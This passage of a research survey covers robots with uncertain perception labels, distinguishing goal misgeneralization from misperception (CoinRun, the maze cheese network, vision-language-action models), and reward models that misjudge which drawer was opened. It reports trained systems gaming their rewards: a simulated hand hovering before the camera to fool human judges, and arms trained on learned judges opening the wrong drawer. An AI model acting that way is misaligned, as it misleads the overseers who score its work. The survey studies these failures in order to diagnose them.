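Independent Belief Updating makes a different mistake at the pyrite cell. After one dig, it gives a probability of 0.6 that the robot has gold. If the robot digs there again, the method treats the second dig as a new chance of success. The robot would lack gold only if both digs had failed, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 on this calculation. After *k* digs, the estimate is

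$$1 - 0.4^k$$

| Digs at the cell | Independent Belief Updating | Correct, given the robot's initial belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.6 |

The ground in that cell is either all gold or all pyrite, so a second dig adds no information. The calculation would be right for one dig in each of two cells, if each cell had a 0.6 chance of gold and their contents were independent.

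This mistake is easy to make with camera frames. Suppose the kitchen robot's classifier gives a 0.6 probability that the object in its gripper is the mug, and it processes ten almost identical frames in a second. If the software treats the frames as independent, it will calculate a 99.99% probability that the robot held the mug in at least one of them. A view from another angle could add evidence, but only if the classifier doesn't make the same error from that angle.

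Planning software can make a similar assumption about places. Taheri and Aksaray describe an earlier planner that treats labels as appearing and disappearing over time, so waiting in a cell gives the desired label another chance to appear. A robot using this planner waits forever if it goes to a pick-up point that does not exist. In tests on 500 simulated maps, the earlier planner completed the delivery task on only 139. Taheri and Aksaray's planner assumes that labels are fixed but unknown, and it updates its beliefs and replans when it sees a cell. It completed the task on all 500 maps, with an average path of 9.75 steps. Adding belief updates and replanning to the earlier planner was enough for it to complete all 500 too, with an average path of 10.67 steps.

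### What the trained agents did

Li and colleagues trained agents in the mining task and three larger simulations. For each of the larger simulations, they trained the abstraction models on 2,000 recorded episodes, and they averaged the results over eight training runs. Temporal Dependency Modelling performed about as well as an agent that could see the true labels in every simulation. An agent that ignored the reward machine and learned from its history made little progress in any of them. The results for the other two methods depended on the task:

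| Task | Naive | Independent Belief Updating | Temporal Dependency Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | often digs at the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen chores | enters the kitchen and does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | enters the kitchen and does the chores |
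| Colour matching | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In the traffic-light task, the agent must fetch a package from beyond a junction. Its only camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light when it drives in reverse. The light is usually not red, so an agent using Naive inference concludes each time that it has not run a red light.

The kitchen agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, and the agent cannot check until it enters the kitchen. Independent Belief Updating treats every step outside as another 1/3 chance that the chore is done, so its estimate for each chore after *t* steps is $1 - (2/3)^t$. After ten steps this is 98%, which gives the agent no reason to go in. Naive inference assumes that no chore is done, because 1/3 is less than 1/2. This false belief leads to the right behaviour.

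All of these agents received rewards based on the true state of the world during training, so rewarding an agent this way does not guarantee that it learns to avoid its perceptual mistakes. In the mining task, Naive inference gives the same estimate after the agent digs up pyrite as after it digs up gold. The learning rule in that test also shared much of what it learned between situations with the same estimate, so success with real gold could have made taking pyrite to the depot seem worthwhile.

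In the colour-matching task, a robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name. All three methods succeeded, but only Temporal Dependency Modelling gave accurate estimates when the car moved at random. Uncertainty was greatest at the distance where a pillar starts to count as touched, and a trained car could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer.

Li and colleagues' 2022 paper varied the size of the errors in the mining task. A method like Naive inference worked well with small errors but failed once an error moved a square's probability across 50%. Independent Belief Updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in one square. A version that counted each square only once was much more robust. Since both versions used the same flawed probabilities, this suggests that repeated counting caused most of the poor performance.

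### Learning the machine from noisy labels

In these experiments, the designer wrote the reward machine and the agent had to cope with uncertain labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method for agents that also have to learn the reward machine.

Their sensors produce less certainty than their accuracy suggests. In one example, an agent moves around an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65%, because the 106 cells without coffee produce about half as many detections as the two cells with it:

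$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 0.65$$

Prob-IRM records these probabilities during each attempt at a task. It then draws ten definite histories from each record by randomly setting each symbol to true or false according to its probability. A logic-based learning program looks for a simple machine that explains most of these histories. The agent trains with that machine, and if the machine's estimates disagree too often with how attempts ended, the program looks for a new one.

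Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM with sensor confidence of 100%, 90% and 80%. In most tests, these levels applied to the sensor for the first symbol the task required. On two office tasks, fetching coffee and fetching coffee and mail, Prob-IRM performed about as well as a hand-written machine at all three levels. A method that ignored noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. At 80% confidence, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did less well with four and very badly with five. If each detection has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right falls from 51% for three detections to 33% for five, so fewer of the recorded histories are free of errors.

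Prob-IRM uses Independent Belief Updating, so it has the same weakness. If the agent stays in the coffee cell and the sensor keeps detecting coffee, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it had little practical effect in their experiments.

The problem could matter more for their agents than for Li and colleagues', because it also affects the reward. Prob-IRM rewards changes in belief, so if the estimated probability of success rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in one step, the agent earns 0.5 regardless of what happened. An agent could therefore earn reward by letting false evidence of success build up. In a test with noise in all the sensors, the handwritten machine accumulated a false probability of success, which could end attempts early. The learned machine accumulated it more slowly and performed better.

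### Specifications that mention confidence

Another approach includes the uncertainty in the goal specification. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) contrasts two ways to write a condition about an object on the road. One uses a symbol that is true if the object really is a pedestrian. The other describes an entry in an object detector's output, such as object 1, class "car", probability 0.9.

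Timed Quality Temporal Logic is a language for conditions of the second kind. *PerceMon* (2021) explains that formulas in this language can refer to all the objects in a video frame, and to the identity, class and confidence that the detector gives each one. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses a related language to write requirements for the detector. One requires that an object's class probability not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops too low. Another requires the detector to give a new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. These rules can catch a detector that switches between "mug" and "bowl", but a detector that immediately labels a bowl as a mug and keeps that label satisfies both.

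Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, write a robot's mission in terms of its own uncertain map. The map gives each landmark a range of likely positions and a probability for each class, such as "person" or "pole". The statement "the robot is near an object of class *c*" counts as true when

$$\max_i \Big[\Pr\big(\lVert p - x_i \rVert \le r\big)\; d_i(c)\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

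Here *p* is the robot's position, $x_i$ is the uncertain position of landmark *i*, and $d_i(c)$ is the probability that landmark *i* belongs to class *c*. The designer chooses the distance *r* and the tolerance *δ*. Suppose *δ* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. If a drone has a 95% chance of being within range of a landmark that is 90% likely to be a person, the product is 0.855 and the statement is true. If the landmark is instead only 60% likely to be a person, the product is 0.57 and the statement is false.

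One of Kantaros and colleagues' example missions requires a robot to reach a person without first coming near a pole. A tolerance of 0.2 for the pole condition would be dangerous, because the robot could approach a landmark that was 75% likely to be a pole. The designer needs a tolerance of 0.95 to keep the robot away from anything with at least a 5% chance of being a pole. Each condition in the language has its own tolerance, so the designer can set this one separately.

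Kantaros and colleagues' framework differs from Li and colleagues' mainly in its labelling function, which takes the robot's position and map as input rather than the true state of the world. A drone can therefore always tell whether it has satisfied the formula, but it can also complete its mission by delivering supplies to a pole if it is confident enough that the pole is a person.

Correlated errors can also make the threshold less reliable. Suppose the map initially gives a landmark a 50% chance of being a person, and each detection favours "person" by three to two. If the mapping software treats detections as independent, four of them raise the probability to 84%, which is above the threshold of 0.8. If all four came from the same view, the evidence might justify only 60%.

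A designer can also define the goal in terms of the actual objects and calculate how often perception errors will cause the system to fail. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates the probability that a car satisfies a safety formula, given the true state of its surroundings. It uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each class to objects of each true class. The table gives average error rates, so it doesn't show whether errors occur together. If a classifier misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if it misses the same pedestrians every time.

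### Who supplies the true labels

Defining the goal by the true labelling function makes it harder to train an agent outside a simulator. Li and colleagues' agents can act without the true labels, but they need true rewards during training. Temporal Dependency Modelling, their best method, also needs recorded histories with the reward machine's true states. A simulator can supply these automatically, but in a real kitchen someone has to know which object is the mug. The trained predictor also works for only one reward machine, whereas a classifier that recognises mugs could be used for many tasks.

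Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, similarly object to having to write a labelling function for every environment and task. Their machines don't need one because they apply formulas directly to the agent's observations, and they matched existing reward machines in tests. This works well if the observations contain the relevant facts, such as exact positions. If the observations are camera images, the result is an image goal, and no formula can distinguish a mug from a bowl that produces the same image.

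Other researchers train a network to do the labelling. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes a machine that takes a probability for each symbol and can help train the network that supplies those probabilities. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses this approach to learn a labelling function for temporal logic tasks without a label for each observation, so the rewards have to provide the missing information. If a trainer rewarded the robot for the red bowl as well as the mug, the network could learn a "mug" symbol that covers both.

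Taheri and Aksaray avoid the problem of misidentified objects by assuming that the robot can read the true labels of nearby cells. In their drone tests, they put printed markers at the relevant places for the camera to read. The owner of a kitchen robot could stick a similar marker on her mug. Their proof that the robot will complete its task depends on this assumption, so it applies when the robot doesn't know where the mug is, but not when it mistakes the bowl for a mug.

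Unlike Li and colleagues' best method, Prob-IRM does not require true labels for each step, but its agent must know for certain when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. The kitchen robot's owner would have to look in the sink once after each attempt, which is much less work than labelling every frame.

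Despite these difficulties, a designer can still define the goal using the objects' true labels, because a statement such as "The mug is in the sink" is true or false whether or not anyone has checked. The designer needs to obtain those labels only to train the robot on that goal or test whether it succeeded.

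## Telling a wrong goal from mistaken perception

A score based on the true labels shows that the robot failed when it put the bowl in the sink, but not why. The robot may have mistaken the bowl for the mug it was trying to move. Or it may have identified both objects correctly and moved the bowl for another reason, such as a habit of taking whatever is on the left. Better vision would prevent the misidentification but wouldn't change the habit.

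In alignment research, *goal misgeneralization* means that a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Two papers defined the term in 2022, and their definitions treat misidentified objects differently.

### Two definitions from 2022

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill at the game.

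Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory *τ*, which is the path the policy takes. One treats the policy as an *agent* that pursues some reward function *R*. The other treats it as a *device* *d*, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (*η*):

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

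A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each candidate agent wants to reach one particular square. Each candidate device reacts only to the type of square it is facing, such as a wall or the goal. The researchers generated four kinds of trajectory by rule and calculated both mixtures. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory:

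| Trajectory | −log of agent mixture | −log of device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless they meet a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

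The calculation can distinguish a policy that heads for the wrong square from one that fails to navigate, but it can't distinguish a wrong goal from mistaken perception. Suppose an agent's objective is to reach the goal wherever it is, but its vision always places the goal at the old location. It will take the same path as an agent whose objective is to reach the old location, so the mixtures will give both agents the same probabilities.

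The paper doesn't make clear whether recognising objects is part of an agent's capabilities or part of its goal. It says that an agent trained to reach a coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere, which sounds like a failure of perception. But it describes capabilities as roughly corresponding to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function, and recognising a coin doesn't fit neatly under either.

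Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the condition that, in the new setting, the model must have the capabilities it needs for the intended goal yet behave consistently with a different goal. They provisionally define a capability as something the model could be tuned to do well quickly, compared with learning it from scratch.

In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its camera image upside down, it got stuck, which they classify as a loss of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following the partner and collecting penalties. They classify this as goal misgeneralization because the agent could still navigate and observe the penalties.

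In another example, an assistant chooses flights by weighing their cost, their number of stops and whether they fly at night. Changing the weights could make it choose the most expensive flight, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because the model has no feature for that. Shah and colleagues therefore say it lacks the capability to choose that trip.

We can apply both definitions to a kitchen robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen and skilfully puts the bowl in the sink:

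| Why the robot moves the bowl | Goal-directed but unrewarded? | Would quick tuning get it to fetch the mug? |
|---|---|---|
| Its images do not show the difference | yes | no |
| Its vision has no feature that separates mugs from bowls | yes | no |
| Its vision has swapped the two labels | yes | probably |
| It identifies both but has learned to take the object on the left | yes | probably |

Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only a "yes" in the middle column, so all four robots show goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires a "yes" in the last column, which excludes the robots that can't tell the objects apart. Both definitions include the robot with swapped labels, although by Ward and colleagues' definition of intention that robot was trying to put the mug in the sink.

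Shah and colleagues also extend the idea to systems that only classify images. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on pictures where every wolf stood in snow. The classifier then labelled animals in snow as wolves and all others as huskies. Shah and colleagues say one can interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. On that interpretation, a vision system that labels every red vessel "mug" has the goal of detecting red vessels. Any consistent error of perception then counts as a wrong goal, which doesn't help an engineer find which part of the robot to repair.

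### What the coin experiments leave open

The CoinRun agent may have registered the coin and ignored it, or not registered it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward, which suggests that it had been touching the coin only by accident. But this result would be expected whether the agent couldn't recognise the coin or could recognise it but didn't have reaching it as a goal.

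Langosco and colleagues studied the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. In 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But maps of the pixels that influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin, so the network may have detected the coin to some degree.

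Another of their tests makes it unlikely that the agent mistook the end wall for the coin, a confusion that was possible because the two always appeared together in training. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and continued to the right in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent that had mistaken the wall for the coin should have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

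Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. But both groups trained new agents for these comparisons, so the more varied coin positions could have taught them to recognise coins in unfamiliar places, to pursue coins instead of the end of the level, or both.

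### Editing where a network sees the cheese

Researchers can sometimes tell a wrong goal from mistaken perception by looking inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In mazes where the network had to choose between the two, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate.

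Halfway through the network, the picture of the maze has become 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In eleven of them, the high numbers moved with the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with those from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the network mainly by encoding where the cheese was.

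The researchers then set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high value. The network often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for spots near the route to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. But the channels track the cheese's position in the maze, so they could instead record where the cheese is. If so, the edit made the network misperceive the cheese's location, and the network pursued its usual goal in the wrong place.

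A second edit supports this interpretation. The researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the picture, then subtracted that difference while the network moved through the maze. The network mostly stopped going to the cheese. An earlier forum post about the same project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), examined whether the subtraction had removed the network's ability to see cheese at that location. If it had, the same subtraction should work in other mazes with cheese in the same place, and it did. The network should also behave exactly as it would in a maze without cheese, which it often but not always did. Adding the difference instead had little effect, as expected if the network could already see the cheese.

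In contrast, the network's own failures do not seem to come from misperception. The eleven channels track the cheese in different parts of the maze, and the network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels signal a direction to move. When the cheese was outside the top-right block, these channels often still pointed towards the corner. The network thus seems to detect the cheese halfway through its layers but, in some mazes, output a direction that doesn't depend on it.

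### Looking at one object and reaching for another

Robot models can show the same separation. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models on simulated tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five models almost always first closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training, which was where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes.

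To find out whether the models had located the moved object, the researchers measured *attention*, the weights that control how much each piece of a network's input draws on the others. They compared how much the words naming the object drew on each patch of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In two related models, π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not shift to the new position.

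Attention on an object does not prove that the model uses what it finds there, so Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement:

- In the *grounding pathway*, image patches draw on the instruction, and the planned movement then draws on the image patches.
- In the *direct pathway*, the planned movement draws on the instruction without going through the image.

This test used a stricter count, which left out episodes where the moved object stood in a place that another task had used in training. By this count, the unmodified π0.5 reached the requested object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. When the objects were in their original places, blocking the direct pathway made almost no difference, and the robot reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes.

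These results suggest that π0.5 can often find the moved object, but that the instruction also pulls the arm towards the object's old location. The object was in that location during training, so nothing penalised the model for relying on the location instead of finding the object.

Zhang and colleagues then used the two pathways to correct the model while it runs. π0.5 builds each movement in small steps, and at each step it predicts a velocity *v* that adjusts the planned movement. The researchers repeat the prediction with each pathway blocked. The change that results gives that pathway's contribution, $v_g$ for grounding and $v_d$ for the direct pathway. They then replace *v* with

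$$\tilde{v} = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

This strengthens the influence of the image and removes that of the shortcut, without retraining or outside information about the object's location. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the robot reached the requested object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The robot reached a moved milk carton in 46 of 50 episodes, up from none. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the weights 5 and 1 partly using starting positions that were also in the evaluation, which may have inflated the gains a little.

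Neither half of the correction improved reaching when the researchers moved a bottle of barbecue sauce. The model linked the words "BBQ sauce" to the bottle only slightly more than to other objects. The arm went to the old place, as it had with the milk, but the model had a usable percept only of the milk. A single robot can therefore fail for different reasons with different objects, so its owner could not work out what went wrong with the mug from a general verdict on the robot.

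### Choosing the wrong object and tracking it well

A robot can also use its vision competently but act on the wrong object. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which π0.5 was asked to put a plate on a cabinet. It cleanly grasped a bowl and put that there instead, as it had done in training. The researchers examined 381 attempts at altered tasks. The robot followed a behaviour from training in 69% of them and did what the altered task required, or nearly so, in 27%. In the other 4%, its movements became incoherent.

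They also tested how the robot chooses an object separately from how it follows one. The robot still reached the requested object when they moved it by 10 centimetres. When they swapped it with another object, the robot often went to the requested object's usual place and so to the wrong object. They then swapped the objects and also shifted the one that now stood in the usual place. In all nine trials, the robot followed the shifted object. Its cameras were therefore guiding it to an object nobody had requested, whereas the arm in Grant and colleagues' experiments replayed memorised coordinates.

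To see what controls this choice, Chen and colleagues replaced the internal state that π0.5 uses to generate movements with one from a different task, produced from that task's starting image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 when the state came from the original task. But the robot never completed the other task. Because the replacement state reflected both the image and the instruction, the experiment can't show whether it changed the robot's perception or its goal.

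Other evidence suggests that an object's name may have little influence on which object a robot goes for. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested the effect of changing instructions for recorded tasks, using a method called *patching*. They ran a model on the original instruction and on an altered one, then copied one layer's activity from the first run into the second and measured how far the prediction changed. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, deleting the instruction or reversing a direction such as "left" had a strong effect, while naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one.

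For most layers, Wulff and Cangelosi estimated these effects with a faster approximation. The approximation closely matched full patching for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so the results for π0.5 are less certain. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration. A large effect therefore shows that a word influenced the movement, but not that the robot used the word correctly.

The training data help explain why object names matter so little. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that each recording contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so the data vary much less in language. Chen and colleagues add that each instruction usually comes with a narrow range of movements. A robot that repeats the usual movements for an instruction will therefore match the recordings as well as one that looks for the object.

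They address this by adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene has changed. On a physical arm, with 400 demonstrations either way, this raised success at unfamiliar positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. The scenes must also look different. In an early version, they mirrored some scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. This resembles Hespanha and colleagues' condition for verifying a task, since a robot can't learn to act differently in two scenes that it can't tell apart.

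### Correcting the percept

If someone had shouted "That's your father!" to Anscombe's hunter, he would have lowered his rifle, whereas a man who wanted to shoot his father would have fired anyway. The shout corrects the man's belief about what the dark patch is without changing his goal, so his reaction shows whether his perception or his goal was wrong.

The network experiments suggest how to do the same with a robot that has moved the bowl:

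1. Find the internal state that registers the mug. If the robot has a separate matching step, this is the highlight on the image. In a trained network, an engineer can move the mug around and look for activity that moves with it.
2. Check what that state registered when the robot moved the bowl. If it had picked out the real mug, the robot did not act on a mistaken identification.
3. If the state was wrong, replace it with the state that the same network produces when it sees the mug clearly in that position. Keep the instruction and the rest of the network the same.
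4. Run the robot again. As a control, replace the state with one from another scene that contains the same error, which should leave the behaviour unchanged.

If the robot now fetches the mug, mistaken perception explains the failure. If it still takes the bowl, it probably has another goal or a habit. The robot with swapped labels would go to the mug, while the robot that always takes the object on the left would not.

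If attention is a fair guide to what the model detects, the second step would be enough to identify π0.5's failure with the milk. In such a case, the engineer can run the opposite test by leaving the percept unchanged and removing whatever competes with it. Blocking the direct pathway did this and more than doubled the number of correct reaches. But 136 of 200 episodes still had no correct reach, so the shortcut was not the only problem.

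*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) provides related evidence from agents that plan by imagining states to aim for. Many of these agents pursued imagined states they could never reach. Adding a component that rejects such states improved performance in several kinds of agent. Since this component judges only whether a state is reachable, the improvement suggests that false representations had caused much of the poor performance.

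An owner who can't inspect the network can try to correct the robot's perception from outside, for example by turning the mug so that its handle shows. This is a weaker test because it changes the whole image. If the robot then takes the mug, it may have recognised the mug, or the new image may not have triggered an old habit.

### When the test gives no clear answer

The test assumes that an engineer can change what the robot perceives without changing what it pursues, which isn't possible if both depend on the same features. Suppose the network responds only to red rounded things. It perceives the bowl accurately, because the bowl is red and rounded, so the engineer has nothing to correct. Like the blue-minimizing robot, it has no state that could be wrong about what kind of object it faces. The engineer could train it to distinguish mugs from bowls, but that training would also shape how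 it acts on the distinction.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. One could say that it mistook the gem for its target, or that its target had always been anything yellow. If the network represents the target only by its colour, these are two descriptions of the same network, and no edit to it could show that only one is right.

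The cheese channels raise a similar difficulty because the same numbers register the cheese and draw the network towards it. Moving them could therefore count as changing a belief or as changing a goal. With a robot that takes instructions, an engineer could check whether one state serves several goals by telling the robot to "put the mug in the sink" and then to "put everything except the mug in the sink". If correcting the "mug" state makes the robot take the mug the first time and leave it the second, the state works as a percept. If the correction draws the arm towards the mug both times, the state is at least partly a goal. This test can't be used on the maze network because it has only one task.

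A negative result can mean the correction was incomplete. Mini and colleagues scored how readily the network would walk to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. A kitchen robot that still takes the bowl after a correction may be relying on a copy of the error that the engineer missed.

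A positive result can also mislead if the edit is strong enough to force the movement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the grounding contribution with a push in the true direction of the target. For objects more than 30 centimetres from their old place, correct reaches rose from 50% to 81%. Such a push could bring the arm to the mug whatever the robot's goal, so it would not be a fair way to correct the percept. Using a state the network produces by itself reduces this risk.

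Finally, the test shows which part of the robot is faulty but not what caused the fault. If the system that scored the robot in training also mistook bowls for mugs, the robot may have learned to label bowls as mugs because doing so earned reward. Correcting the label would make it fetch the mug, and the engineer would correctly conclude that its perception was at fault in that episode. But further training with the same scoring system could bring the error back.

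## Training on a judge that misidentifies the object

Human judges can also misperceive what a robot has done. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to compare short video clips of its attempts. A model trained on their choices supplied the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so the judges thought it had grasped the ball. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

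Human ratings are slow to collect, so many trainers now use a reward model, a neural network that takes a recording of the robot and a written instruction and returns a score. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It learned to predict how far a task had progressed, whether it was complete, and which of two recordings better matched an instruction. To make the scores depend on the instruction, they sometimes paired a recording with the instruction for a different task and labeled its progress as zero.

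In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that grade a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Most available recordings showed successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or by replacing the instruction with one the robot had not carried out. Both projects therefore included examples where a robot did something competently but received no credit because it was not the requested task. A model trained on those examples could still be unable to tell one drawer from another.

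### The middle drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robots against these reward models and checked what the robots did. In their main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. They judged the outcome from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never had access to.

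A diffusion policy controlled the arm. This is a network that turns random noise into a short series of movements, guided by camera images. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for about 5,000 attempts per run. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success, based on eight frames from a separate camera. In a control experiment, the reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

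| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. The control used the same starting policy and training method, so the reward must account for the difference. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. Over all eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success came from attempts that opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one, so the success rate overstated the benefit of the training.

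Under the published recipe, a judge can favour the wrong drawer in more than one way. The recipe penalises the robot for each step and ends the attempt once Robometer's probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this test stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also stopped the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for successes, so they received a smaller total penalty.

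The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Luo and colleagues tested the starting policy, three Robometer-trained policies and three control policies on the arm without further training, running 120 trials for each of the three kinds of policy. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% with the Robometer-trained policies and 10.0% with the controls. Success rose from 10.8% with the starting policy to 17.5% with the Robometer-trained policies and 20.0% with the controls. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the Robometer-trained and control policies has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but each Robometer-trained policy made more of these failures than any control policy.

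### Why the usual checks pass

Before using a reward model, trainers normally check that it scores successes above failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but it fell to 0.539, close to guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-object ones.

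The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was .914, so

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Robometer could have ranked every wrong-object failure above every success and still scored about .76 overall.

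The second usual check is whether the robot succeeds more often after training. It did, and only the comparison with the control showed that something was wrong. Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of robots trained with it, and concluded that offline accuracy is a useful guide. The drawer results don't contradict this, because a correlation with success doesn't show what the robot does when it fails.

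To find out how much the instruction mattered, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions:

| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score of attempts that opened the middle drawer | Average score of wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | .68 | .62 |
| Open the top drawer | .75 | .60 |
| Pick up the cup | .01 | .02 |

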